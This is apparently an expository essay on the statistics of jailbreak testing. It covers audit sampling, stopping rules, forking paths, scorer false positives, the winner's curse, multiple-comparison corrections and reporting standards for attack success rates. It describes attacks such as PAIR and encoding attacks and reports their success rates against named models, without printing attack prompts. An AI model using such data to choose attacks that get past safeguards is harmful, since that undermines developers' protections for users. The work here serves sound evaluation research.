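The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions, with right and wrong answers simulated so that the weak group was known. The target accuracy was 85%, and in the most severe case accuracy in chemistry was between 25% and 40%. The researchers ran 100 audits per setting, each examining up to 250 questions. Auditors that adapted their sampling to results found the weakness much more often than those that followed a fixed plan. An auditor told where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 questions.

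When the simulated system had no weakness, none of the methods reported one. This was a fairly easy check to pass, because accuracy in chemistry was 92% to 96% in that case, well above the target. The description of the experiment is also unclear about the sampling. In one place the auditor draws from a group of suspect questions, and in another it picks the question with the lowest predicted accuracy, which isn't a random draw.

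In the second experiment, the system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. With a target of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the list of categories.

Audits with a fixed sampling plan often ended in a pass even when a weakness existed. Such a pass is a valid statement about that auditor, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the system is robust. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies robustness only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to find any weakness eventually.

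They did not test the method on jailbreaks, but it is simple to adapt. Performance would be the share of requests on which the model resists the attack, and a weak group might be requests that involve one kind of harm or are written in one language. A successful audit would support the claim that the attack breaks more than, say, 15% of requests in some group that makes up at least 5% of the total. That is useful to a developer, but it isn't an ASR for the whole list. If a language model writes the requests, the claim applies to the mix of requests it produces, and the weak group may be rarer in real use.

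### Whether the stopping rule matters at all

Many statisticians reject the idea that a study's evidence depends on when the researchers planned to stop. P-values do depend on that plan. Suppose a developer wants to show that a defence keeps an attack's success rate below 10%. The attack fails on 29 requests and succeeds on the thirtieth, and testing ends there. If the developer planned to test 30 requests, the p-value is the chance of at most one success in 30 at a true rate of 10%, which is 18%. If the developer planned to stop at the first success, the p-value is the chance that the first success takes at least 30 requests, which is 4.7%. The same results are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

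Critics find this absurd because the developer's private intentions have no effect on the model. For any true rate p, the probability of this exact sequence is p(1 − p)^29 under both plans. Those who follow the likelihood principle hold that the data provide evidence about p only through this expression, so the evidence is identical. Bayesians reach the same conclusion using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis allows several rates, the probability of the data is averaged over a prior distribution on those rates. A stopping rule that depends only on the observed data multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who reports a Bayes factor cannot mislead anyone by hiding optional stopping.

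Frequentists reply that readers need to know how often a procedure misleads, which depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. Some Bayesian summaries are as easy to manipulate as a p-value. With a flat prior on the difference between two attacks' success rates, the Bayesian 95% interval is practically the same as the ordinary confidence interval. A team that keeps sampling until the interval excludes zero will eventually get that result, even if the attacks are equally strong.

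A Bayes factor against a single precise hypothesis resists this, for a reason both camps accept. If the hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor behaves like the wealth of someone betting at fair odds, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The bet with L = 5 is an example, since its multipliers of 5.75 and 0.75 are the probabilities of a success and a failure at a true rate of 28.75%, divided by their probabilities at 5%.

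Researchers still disagree about hypotheses that cover many possibilities, such as "the two attacks have the same success rate, whatever it is". *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) shows that the 5% limit then generally holds only on average over the prior, so the chance of a false finding can be higher for some true values. Certain tests with a suitable symmetry are exceptions, provided the stopping rule respects the same symmetry. They include the Bayesian t-test with a particular prior on the spread of the data. Betting only on requests where exactly one attack succeeds avoids the problem, because if the success rates are equal, each attack is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, whatever the shared rate is.

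Stopping a study based on its odds can also make those odds inaccurate, depending on the prior. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated studies that stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 observations. Among studies that reported a given set of odds, the two hypotheses were true in that proportion, so Rouder concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, point out that Rouder drew each true effect from the prior used in the analysis. When they instead fixed the effect at a plausible value, the odds from studies that stopped early were too high on average. Rouder's result therefore applies to researchers whose prior fairly describes the world, but many use a default prior for convenience.

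Some default priors also depend on the sampling plan. Jeffreys' prior for a success rate, for example, has one form if researchers fix the number of requests and another if they fix the number of successes, so an analyst who uses it must know the stopping rule to calculate the Bayes factor. Researchers running jailbreak tests can satisfy both camps by testing a precisely stated rate with a prior or bet chosen before the first result.

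## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Choosing the scorer, budget or requests after seeing the results can mislead readers as badly as choosing when to stop. This can happen even if a team runs only one analysis and never looks for a flattering one.

### How a single analysis can mislead

A p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with different data, as the dispute over stopping rules showed. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) builds its argument on this point.

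Let y be the data, φ the choices in the analysis (such as which cases to include and which outcome to measure) and T the resulting test. In a planned study, the researchers fix φ first and then compute T(y; φ). In p-hacking, they compute T for many values of φ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken worry about researchers who compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. These researchers can truthfully say they ran one test, but other data would have led them to run a different one. Openly testing many hypotheses is less of a problem, because readers can count the tests and correct for them.

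Suppose two equally strong attacks are tested on a list of requests, half about fraud and half about hacking. A team notices that the gap between the attacks is wider on one half, thinks of a good reason for it, and tests that half at the 5% level. The result is significant whenever a test of either half would be, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the team would also have tested the full list when it showed the strongest evidence of a gap, the rate is about 11.5%.

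The same thing can happen with scorers. Suppose a trained classifier gives a new attack a disappointing success rate. The team reads the responses, finds harmful passages the classifier missed because they were part of a story, and switches to a language model as its scorer. The switch is reasonable, since Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of gap. But if the classifier had given a high rate, the team would probably have read the responses less closely and left its false positives in place.

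Gelman and Loken believe the many researchers who say they chose their analysis in good faith, but they use two psychology studies to show why good faith is not enough. The same journal published both studies in the same year, and both looked for effects of the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice had support in earlier work, and each gave a significant result. Neither team had committed to its choice in advance, so readers cannot know whether it would have chosen the same days if the data had looked different. Gelman (2016) adds that disclosing every analysis does not make a p-value valid, because it also depends on the analyses researchers would have run on different data.

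Gelman and Loken don't conclude that such findings are false. They also say the problem is minor when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is accurate. No plausible choice of analysis would account for the gap between 78% and 0.6% that Hughes and colleagues found on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a five-point lead on 50 requests with an unreliable scorer is much more likely to depend on that choice.

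### Seventy-two success rates from one set of responses

Anyone who analyses a jailbreak test has to choose a scorer, a rating threshold for success, the number of attempts to count and the subset of requests to include. Three scorers, three thresholds, four attempt limits and two subsets give 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 possible success rates from the same stored responses. The analyst must also decide how to treat partial answers, empty responses and provider errors. If errors can either count as failures or be excluded from the total, there are 144 possible rates. Attack settings and model versions add more choices, but these require new responses.

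If a team compares two equally strong attacks in all 72 ways at the 5% level, it will find 3.6 significant differences on average. The chance of finding at least one would be 97.5% if the comparisons were independent, and 5% if they always agreed. Since the comparisons share the same responses, the actual chance should be between the two.

The table below shows twelve of the possible rates for the 100-request example, using three of the earlier scoring rules and four budgets. The scorers have the same error rates as before, and their errors are independent.

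| Scoring rule | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two scorers | 0.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| One scorer | 1.9% | 8.8% | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| Either of two scorers | 3.0% | 13.6% | 24.7% | 70.1% |
| True rate | 1.0% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 18.5% |

A tester could easily defend any of these choices, yet the highest rate is more than 80 times the lowest. Changing the budget changes what the rate measures, but the scoring rules are competing ways to measure the same thing.

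### How labelling choices change conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such choices matter when a language model labels the data. They tested social science hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. These hypotheses have the same form as a comparison between two attacks, since both concern whether the share of texts with some label differs between two groups.

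The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they ran a regression on the human labels and another on each set of model labels. They counted an error when the two led to different conclusions.

Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference, was 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models.

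Those figures are averages over ordinary choices of prompt. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could get it much more often by choosing among the combinations of model and prompt, of which there were at least 90 for each hypothesis. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it for 98% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could invent or hide a difference about 70% of the time.

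Some of these errors are minor. Human labels from a limited sample can't establish whether a real difference exists. If they give a p-value of 6% and the model's labels give 4%, the study counts an error even though the evidence is almost the same. Errors were most common near the 5% threshold but remained frequent far from it. The study also used models from 2025 or earlier.

Baumann and colleagues point out that this problem, unlike p-hacking, changes the data before any analysis begins, so the two can add up. In a jailbreak study, rewording the scorer's instructions changes the data in this way. They found that 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. But a sample that small will often miss real differences.

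### What the best attack setting leaves out

Attack settings also affect the result, and papers often report only one or a few. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks on 100 *HarmBench* requests. The first, PAIR, uses a helper model to revise the prompt after each failure. They ran it with nine settings, combining three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds. The second attack encodes the request, and they ran it with 36 settings.

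| Attack and tested model | Best setting | Average setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The best setting's rate overstates how often a typical setting succeeds, and it leaves out requests that only other settings break. On Mistral-7B, a developer who fixed only the 69 requests that the best PAIR setting broke would leave at least 19 others exposed. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal therefore want papers to report all three figures in the table. They also propose a measure of sensitivity, (best − average) ÷ best, which is 0 when all settings do equally well and close to 1 when only one works.

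Unequal budgets explain part of both gaps. The 39.7% average for PAIR includes runs with one or two rounds. Among the three-round runs, the average is 59%, so the best template leads by 10 points instead of 29. The 88% figure comes from up to nine prompts per request, while the best setting used at most three. With one round per template, three prompts in total, the templates together broke 48% of requests, while a single template with three rounds broke between 53% and 69%. The researchers never reran the same template from scratch, so their results can't separate the benefit of varied templates from the benefit of more tries.

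The encoding attack's average depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. By the paper's definition, the best setting on each model leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the code does nothing. Most settings that did change letters almost never worked on these small models. Adding more such settings would lower the average without making the attack weaker.

Combining 36 settings also gives the scorer 36 chances per request to mark a failure as a success. On Llama 3.1 8B, 24 of the settings produced no scored successes in 2,400 responses, so false positives must be rare in those settings. If the scorer wrongly flagged 1% of failures under the other 12, it would still count about 11% of unbroken requests as broken.

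### The winner's curse

A spread from 0% to 81% reflects real differences between settings. Smaller gaps may be due to chance, and the highest observed rate then overstates that setting's true success rate, a bias known as the winner's curse.

Suppose a tester tries ten equally strong variants of the attack in the 100-request example. With one scorer, each variant has an expected ASR@50 of 50.4%, but individual results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The highest of the ten will average about 57%. With a perfect scorer, results vary much less, and the highest would average 19.9%, compared with a true rate of 18.5%.

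The standard precaution is to report the winning variant's success rate on requests that weren't used to choose it. The expected rate then falls back to 50.4%. This removes the seven points due to luck but not the 32 due to false successes, because the scorer makes the same kinds of mistake on new requests.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks. It split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, picking the best model on one half and checking that model's score on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 250 tasks in each half, the winner's score was 1.96 points too high on average. A statistical correction reduced the error to 0.18 points. A lead of a point or two at the top of such a leaderboard may therefore come entirely from picking the highest score.

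Splitting the requests makes the reported rate less precise. The earlier confidence interval of 11% to 27%, for 18 successes in 100 requests, widens to about 9% to 31% for 9 in 50. A tester could use a smaller share for selection, as *HarmBench* does, or write new requests for the final test. The reserved requests can serve as a final test only once, because a tester who dislikes the result and tries another variant has made them part of the selection.

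### Correcting a table of attacks and models

A table that compares several attacks or models creates many chances for a false finding, even if the team planned every comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, which gives six pairs to compare. Testing each pair at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 simulated studies. The rate would have been 26.5% if the tests were independent, but tests that share a model tend to produce false differences in the same studies. Dividing the 5% by six, the Bonferroni correction, reduced the rate to 4.2%.

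Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of comparisons. If it is at or below that threshold, the tester compares the next with 5% divided by the number of comparisons left, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

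Suppose a team compares its attack with five rivals:

| Rival | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 5% ÷ 5 = 1% | Significant |
| B | 1.1% | 5% ÷ 4 = 1.25% | Significant |
| C | 2.0% | 5% ÷ 3 = 1.67% | Not significant; stop |
| D | 2.2% | 5% ÷ 2 = 2.5% | Not significant, because the procedure has stopped |
| E | 20% | 5% ÷ 1 = 5% | Not significant, because the procedure has stopped |

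Without a correction, the team would claim to beat four rivals. With Bonferroni, it could claim to beat only A, and with Holm, only A and B.

To see why the error rate is at most 5%, suppose that k of the differences are not real. Until the procedure makes its first false claim, all k of those comparisons remain to be tested, so the threshold is at most 5% ÷ k. By the Bonferroni bound, the chance that any of the k p-values falls below that threshold is at most 5%.

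In a real example from Mandujano Reyes, six language models answered 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without a correction, and three still did with either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. One of those three was not significant under another reasonable statistical model, where its p-value was 0.34% against a threshold of 0.33%.

Readers who want the size of each difference need simultaneous confidence intervals, which are wide enough that every interval contains its true value at least 95% of the time. With five intervals, each needs a confidence level of about 99%, which makes it 31% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of eight models crossed with five prompts. The 40 combinations make 780 pairs, and the intervals have to be about twice as wide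 as usual.

These corrections are stricter than necessary when comparisons are strongly correlated, as they are on shared requests. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for tests with at least 30 items. It accounts for the correlations by resampling the data to estimate how large the biggest difference due to chance tends to be.

A team can also reduce the penalty by choosing which comparisons to make before it sees the results. A table of 17 attacks contains 136 pairs, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.04%. If the team commits to testing only whether its own attack beats the other 16, the threshold is 0.31%. None of these corrections can account for forking paths, because nobody knows how many comparisons the team would have made if the data had been different.

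### Preregistration, multiverse analysis and new data

Preregistration addresses forking paths by having researchers write down their hypotheses and analysis and deposit a dated copy before they collect the data. When a language model is the scorer, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to fix its instructions and model version, along with a rule for disagreements and refusals. It also asks them to report how many prompts they tried beforehand and on which models. If a researcher tried 15 versions, the one in the plan may be the one that happened to give the expected result, even if the researcher did nothing wrong.

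*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration and argues that they should. It acknowledges that researchers in other fields find preregistration stressful and slow but recommend it overall.

Registering a plan for a jailbreak test is usually weaker protection than registering one for a clinical trial, because the tested model is already available and a team can run the whole experiment in private, pick the most favorable analysis and then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the study before running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody could have tested in advance.

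They tried this on two labelling tasks in which the effect was absent by design, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. A combination that produced a false effect on one model produced none on the next in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. The same happened in six of seven cases in their own preregistered run. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

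The 32 of 44 reflects luck more than differences between models. That task asked which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, and the researchers counted a false effect when a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time on 100 items. In their published results, 24% of all valid combinations met that threshold, compared with 27% of those that had met it on the previous model. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, as the winner's curse would suggest.

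Jailbreak testers could apply this method to the scorer by waiting for a new scoring model. Results from a new target model are harder to interpret. If an attack fails on the next release, it may have worked by luck before, or the developer may have fixed the weakness.

In a multiverse analysis, researchers instead run every defensible analysis and report all the results, as the table of twelve rates does on a small scale. This needs no advance plan, works on old data, and can reveal disagreements that a single preregistered analysis would hide. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card (a ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

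But someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. Thomas and colleagues object that a researcher can choose the set to make a result look stable. The set may also be incomplete. In a study that Balaji and colleagues describe, AI agents analysed a dataset on their own, and about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from their work didn't fit the categories prepared in advance. Including poor analyses can also skew an average. The table's ASR@50 column averages 46%, far above the true 18.5%, because two of the three scoring rules count too many false successes. A multiverse is better for showing which choices matter than for producing a final number.

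Repeating a test on new requests protects against luck in any choice the tester made earlier, including unrecorded ones. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of Gelman and Loken's paper, describes psychologists who found a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample. Going by the first result, the repeat had a 99% chance of being significant, but its p-value was 0.59.

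For most automated jailbreak tests, the best combination is a short preregistered plan and a final run on unused requests. Collecting new responses costs less than recruiting new patients or survey participants, so testers have less excuse than most researchers for skipping the final run. If they can't collect new responses, a multiverse analysis of the stored ones is the best remaining option.

### When the red team cannot plan ahead

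Red teamers can object that they don't know what they will find. The most useful attack may come from an odd response on the third day, which a fixed plan would have kept anyone from following up. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this view, writing that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance and that preregistration cannot be a general solution.

A red team does not need to preregister its search. It can change prompts, scorers and targets as it learns, and one confirmed example is enough to show that a jailbreak exists. If the team wants to report a success rate, it can freeze the attack it found, write down the scorer, budget and counting rule, and then run the attack on requests it did not use in the search.

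Human red teamers may not be able to specify an attack in advance, because their skill lies in improvising. They can still fix conditions such as the list of requests, the hours allowed for each one and the scoring criterion, while choosing prompts as they go. The result then estimates what people with that skill achieve in that time. If the developer patches the weakness or withdraws the model before a final run, the team can publish its examples and label any success rate exploratory.

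A plan can also include decisions that depend on the data, as long as the team sets the rule before seeing the data. For example, a team might commit to reading every flagged response if its scorer agrees with human labels on fewer than 95% of a sample. A team can also depart from its plan if it discloses the change. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests combinations of jailbreak defences, fixed its hypotheses and main comparisons before the first run. One planned comparison then proved impossible because one of the two defences let nothing through under the first attack. The researchers added another pair and reported the change, so readers can give that comparison less weight than the planned ones.

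## Reporting a success rate that others can compare

A team can follow all the earlier advice and still publish a success rate that others can't use. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define their success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. They ran new experiments for their own case study because logs from earlier work lacked the necessary detail.

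### What existing proposals ask for

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, choose estimands that support the intended claim, and check that answering each request would be harmful. They also recommend reporting the scorer's performance separately for each tested model and attack. Researchers could follow all of these recommendations without reporting the scorer's version or when testing ended.

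Nguyen and colleagues propose a much longer minimum record, including easily forgotten details such as failed calls, scorer outputs that nobody could interpret, and whether an average gives equal weight to each request or to each kind of harm. Their own study falls short of it because it documents no repeated full runs, no attempt histories for each request and no formal procedure for human labels.

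Two other proposals from 2026 focus on the scorer. Fiedler asks researchers to report the scorer's TPR, its FPR and the difference between them, to explain what kind of randomness each confidence interval covers, and to weaken their claims when the scorer performs badly. Monteuuis and colleagues ask researchers to report the scorer's temperature, the number of consecutive "harmful" verdicts required during the search and in the final scoring, and confidence intervals.

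Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the tested model's temperature when resending prompts moved success rates by up to 18 percentage points but never changed the ranking of the attacks. They consider temperature secondary, while Nguyen and colleagues want it recorded. Temperature belongs in the report because a shift that large matters to anyone who wants the rate itself.

Government guidance is less specific to jailbreaks. The US standards agency, NIST, released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, and guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, is broader still.

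*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives joint advice from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain and the United States. It advises evaluators to check automatic scorers against human judgements, keep logs of both the tested model and the scorer, and state how they combine repeated trials. However, it excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. It refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute for more detail on splitting test data.

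Some of this advice needs adjusting for jailbreak tests, because a scorer can distort the comparison between models even when it is used for all of them. The Network says that using the same scorer ensures a comparison of the outputs themselves, but Chouldechova and colleagues give a counterexample. Two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the scorer correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

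The Network also suggests, as a starting point, using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result. With 100 requests, that could leave 25 for the final run, and five successes in 25 have a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 41%. A jailbreak team should usually keep most of its requests for the final run instead.

The closest thing to a standard for jailbreak testing comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons (2026) calls for documented attack settings, rules for choosing variants, tests with and without the attack, and a separate check of the scorer for each family of attacks. For an earlier draft benchmark, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defined the "Resilience Gap" as the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same scorer for both.

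If the scorer's error rates are also the same in both conditions, its false positives cancel, and the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. But attacks often change the style of responses, which can change these error rates. If an attack raises the FPR from 1% to 5% without ever succeeding, the reported gap will still be four points, so the separate check for each attack family is essential.

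The table compares the proposals. A dash means that the item is not among the recommendations, and the MLCommons column combines its two documents.

| Item | Chouldechova and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Fiedler | Monteuuis and colleagues | International Network | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Yes | Yes | Estimand | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts allowed | In the threat model | Yes | – | – | Number of trials | Single-turn tests |
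| When attempts on a request stop | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Scorer version and settings | – | Yes | – | Temperature, number of verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Scorer errors | By model and attack | By attack or harm, if samples allow | By model | – | Check on a sample | By attack family |
| Uncertainty | – | Repeated full runs | Intervals | Intervals | Intervals | – |
| Unmodified requests as baseline | Resent | Resent and single | – | – | – | Yes |
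| Variants tried | – | – | – | – | Yes | Selection rules |
| Log of attempts | Notes the need | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The proposals largely agree that readers need to know what the rate measures and how well the scorer works. None includes a recommendation to report the rule that ended data collection as a whole, and Fiedler says the work does not address adaptive data collection. The Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice, but the main text gives no instructions for it.

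### A minimum report

In a run of the 100-request example with close to average results, the scorer flags 95 of the 5,000 responses, on 50 different requests. A careful reviewer confirms 45 of the 95, on 18 requests. A paper could report this run as "50% success".

To complete the example for a full report, suppose the team tried three versions of the attack on other requests before the run. Suppose also that resending each unmodified request 50 times produces confirmed successes on four of the requests.

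| Item | Why readers need it | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Without one, nobody can say whether a verdict is wrong | The response gives specific help with the harmful task |
| Unit counted | The share of requests can be many times the share of attempts | Requests with at least one confirmed success, weighted equally |
| Budget and attempts used | More attempts raise the rate | 50 per request, 5,000 in total, each with new wording at temperature 1 |
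| Stopping rule for a request | Stopping on a false positive can prevent a later success | None; every request got 50 attempts |
| Stopping rule for the study | Repeated looks produce false findings | All 100 requests, with no interim analysis |
| Search and final scorers | Different scorers give different rates for the same responses | No search scorer; final scoring by a named classifier version at temperature zero, then by a reviewer |
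| Combination rule | "Either" and "both" can give very different rates | The classifier and the reviewer must both call the same response a success |
| Scorer's error rates for this attack and model | Small errors accumulate over many attempts | Classifier's FPR 1.0%; its TPR could be as low as 48% |
| ASR@1 and larger budgets, with 95% intervals | Attackers differ in how often they can try | 0.9% at 1 attempt (0.5% to 1.3%), 7% at 10 (4% to 11%), 18% at 50 (11% to 27%) |
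| Resent baseline | Repetition alone can break requests | 4% at 50 attempts (1% to 10%) |
| Variants tried | The best of several may owe its lead to luck | Three, on 20 requests outside the test |
| What the team fixed in advance | Readers can separate planned choices from later ones | Everything except the number of unflagged responses to review |

The full report replaces "50% success" with a confirmed rate of 18% within 50 attempts, compared with 4% for resending. With the classifier alone, the resending baseline would have been about 42%, because false positives affect both runs. A paper that gave only the classifier's rates would make the attack look barely better than resending, even though the attack succeeded on more than four times as many requests.

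Reviewing every flagged response also measures the FPR with almost no extra work. The reviewer rejects 50 of the 95 flagged responses, and about 4,950 of the 5,000 responses are failures, so the FPR is about 1%. The exact number of missed successes hardly affects this figure.

The TPR is harder to measure. Suppose the reviewer also reads 300 unflagged responses at random and finds no successes. Up to about 1% of the 4,905 unflagged responses, or 49, could still be successes, in which case the classifier caught only 45 of 94. If those misses fell on other requests, the true ASR@50 would be far above 18%. The team should say that the 18% leaves out successes the classifier missed.

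The intervals treat the 100 requests as a sample from a larger pool. The success rate on these 100 requests alone is less uncertain, because the choice of requests no longer matters. In AI 800-3, NIST similarly separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions.

### A log that others can reanalyse

Other researchers can check and recalculate the rates from a simple table with one row for each verdict. These rows show part of such a log:

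| Run | Request | Attempt | Response code | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 17 | 22 | 9f3a | Classifier | 1 |
| Attack | 17 | 22 | 9f3a | Reviewer | 0 |
| Attack | 17 | 23 | c04e | Classifier | 0 |
| Baseline | 17 | 1 | 71bd | Classifier | 0 |

The whole example needs 10,000 rows for the classifier and about 450 for the reviewer, who read 95 flagged responses from the attack, about 55 from the baseline and the 300 unflagged ones. A response that the reviewer did not read has no reviewer row, because recording a zero would count an unknown as a failure. Failed calls and unreadable verdicts need their own codes for the same reason.

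The log stores a hash of each response instead of the response itself, and it contains no harmful text. A hash is a code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. Real hashes are much longer than the ones shown. Goel and colleagues include a hash registry in the records they want auditors to receive. Nobody can turn a hash back into the text, but someone who guesses a short text can check the guess by hashing it. A team can prevent this by combining each text with a secret key before hashing.

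With these rows, readers can calculate the success rate for any budget up to 50, change the combination rule, or work out the rate that stopping at the first flag would have produced. They can also compare the attack with the baseline on each request. Arawjo's free software for AI evaluation results takes a similar format, with one row for each item, condition and score.

Rescoring with a new scorer or a stricter criterion requires the original responses, so the team should store them securely and let qualified researchers apply for access. It should also record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and label each run as a debugging, development or final run, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. The labels let readers count the versions the team tried before the final one.

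A log is much less useful without the model's name. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for systems from leading vendors without naming them, which is reasonable for a draft benchmark but means outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same systems.

### Reading a paper that omits items

Most published papers will not have such a log, but a reader can sometimes estimate how much of a reported rate is real. Let R be the reported ASR@N, and let F be the chance that the scorer flags at least one of N failures, which is 1 − (1 − FPR)^N if its errors are independent. Suppose the scorer counts every request that truly succeeded. It also counts a share F of the others, so

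true ASR@N ≥ (R − F) ÷ (1 − F)

In the 100-request example, R is 50.4%. If the reader assumes an FPR of 1%, F is 39.5% and the true rate is at least 18.0%. An FPR of 0.5% raises this minimum to 36%, while 1.5% lowers it to zero. If false positives cluster on a few requests, the formula overestimates F, and the true rate is above the calculated minimum. The calculation ignores sampling error, so for a small test the reader should use the lower end of the interval for R.

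The next table shows the FPR at which an attack that never works would be expected to produce the reported rate, again assuming independent errors.

| Reported ASR@N | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.2% | 0.45% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 80% | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.16% |

Many of the scorers described earlier had false positive rates between 0.6% and 16%. If nobody has checked the successes, a rate of 80% from one attempt is therefore still good evidence that the attack works, but the same rate from 1,000 attempts is very weak evidence.

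A reader can also put limits on the rate at a budget the paper did not report. If attempts are independent, each extra attempt adds no more to the success rate than the one before. For any budget M smaller than N, therefore,

(M ÷ N) × ASR@N ≤ ASR@M ≤ ASR@N

An ASR@50 of 18% means that ASR@10 is between 3.6% and 18%. These limits are wide, but they can settle some comparisons between unequal budgets:

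| Attack A at 10 attempts | Attack B at 50 attempts | Which is stronger at equal budgets? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | A at both 10 and 50 |
| 5% | 90% | B at both 10 and 50 |
| 10% | 30% | Unknown |

In the second row, A can reach at most 25% with 50 attempts, and B must reach at least 18% with 10. In the third, A's rate with 50 attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Attacks that learn from refusals can improve faster than these limits allow, so the only rule that still applies to them is that extra attempts never lower the rate. Even that rule assumes the attack would make the same early attempts under both budgets.

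Readers cannot work out F if the paper doesn't give the budget, and they cannot tell how much of the success rate is luck if it doesn't say how many variants the researchers tried. A guessed TPR sets an upper limit only if the scorer's misses don't cluster on certain kinds of harm.

Readers should not compare two rates if the papers use different success criteria or different lists of requests, unless they can use the logs to rescore the requests the papers share. They also should not compare rates when the budgets make it impossible to tell which rate would be higher under the same budget, as in the table's last row.

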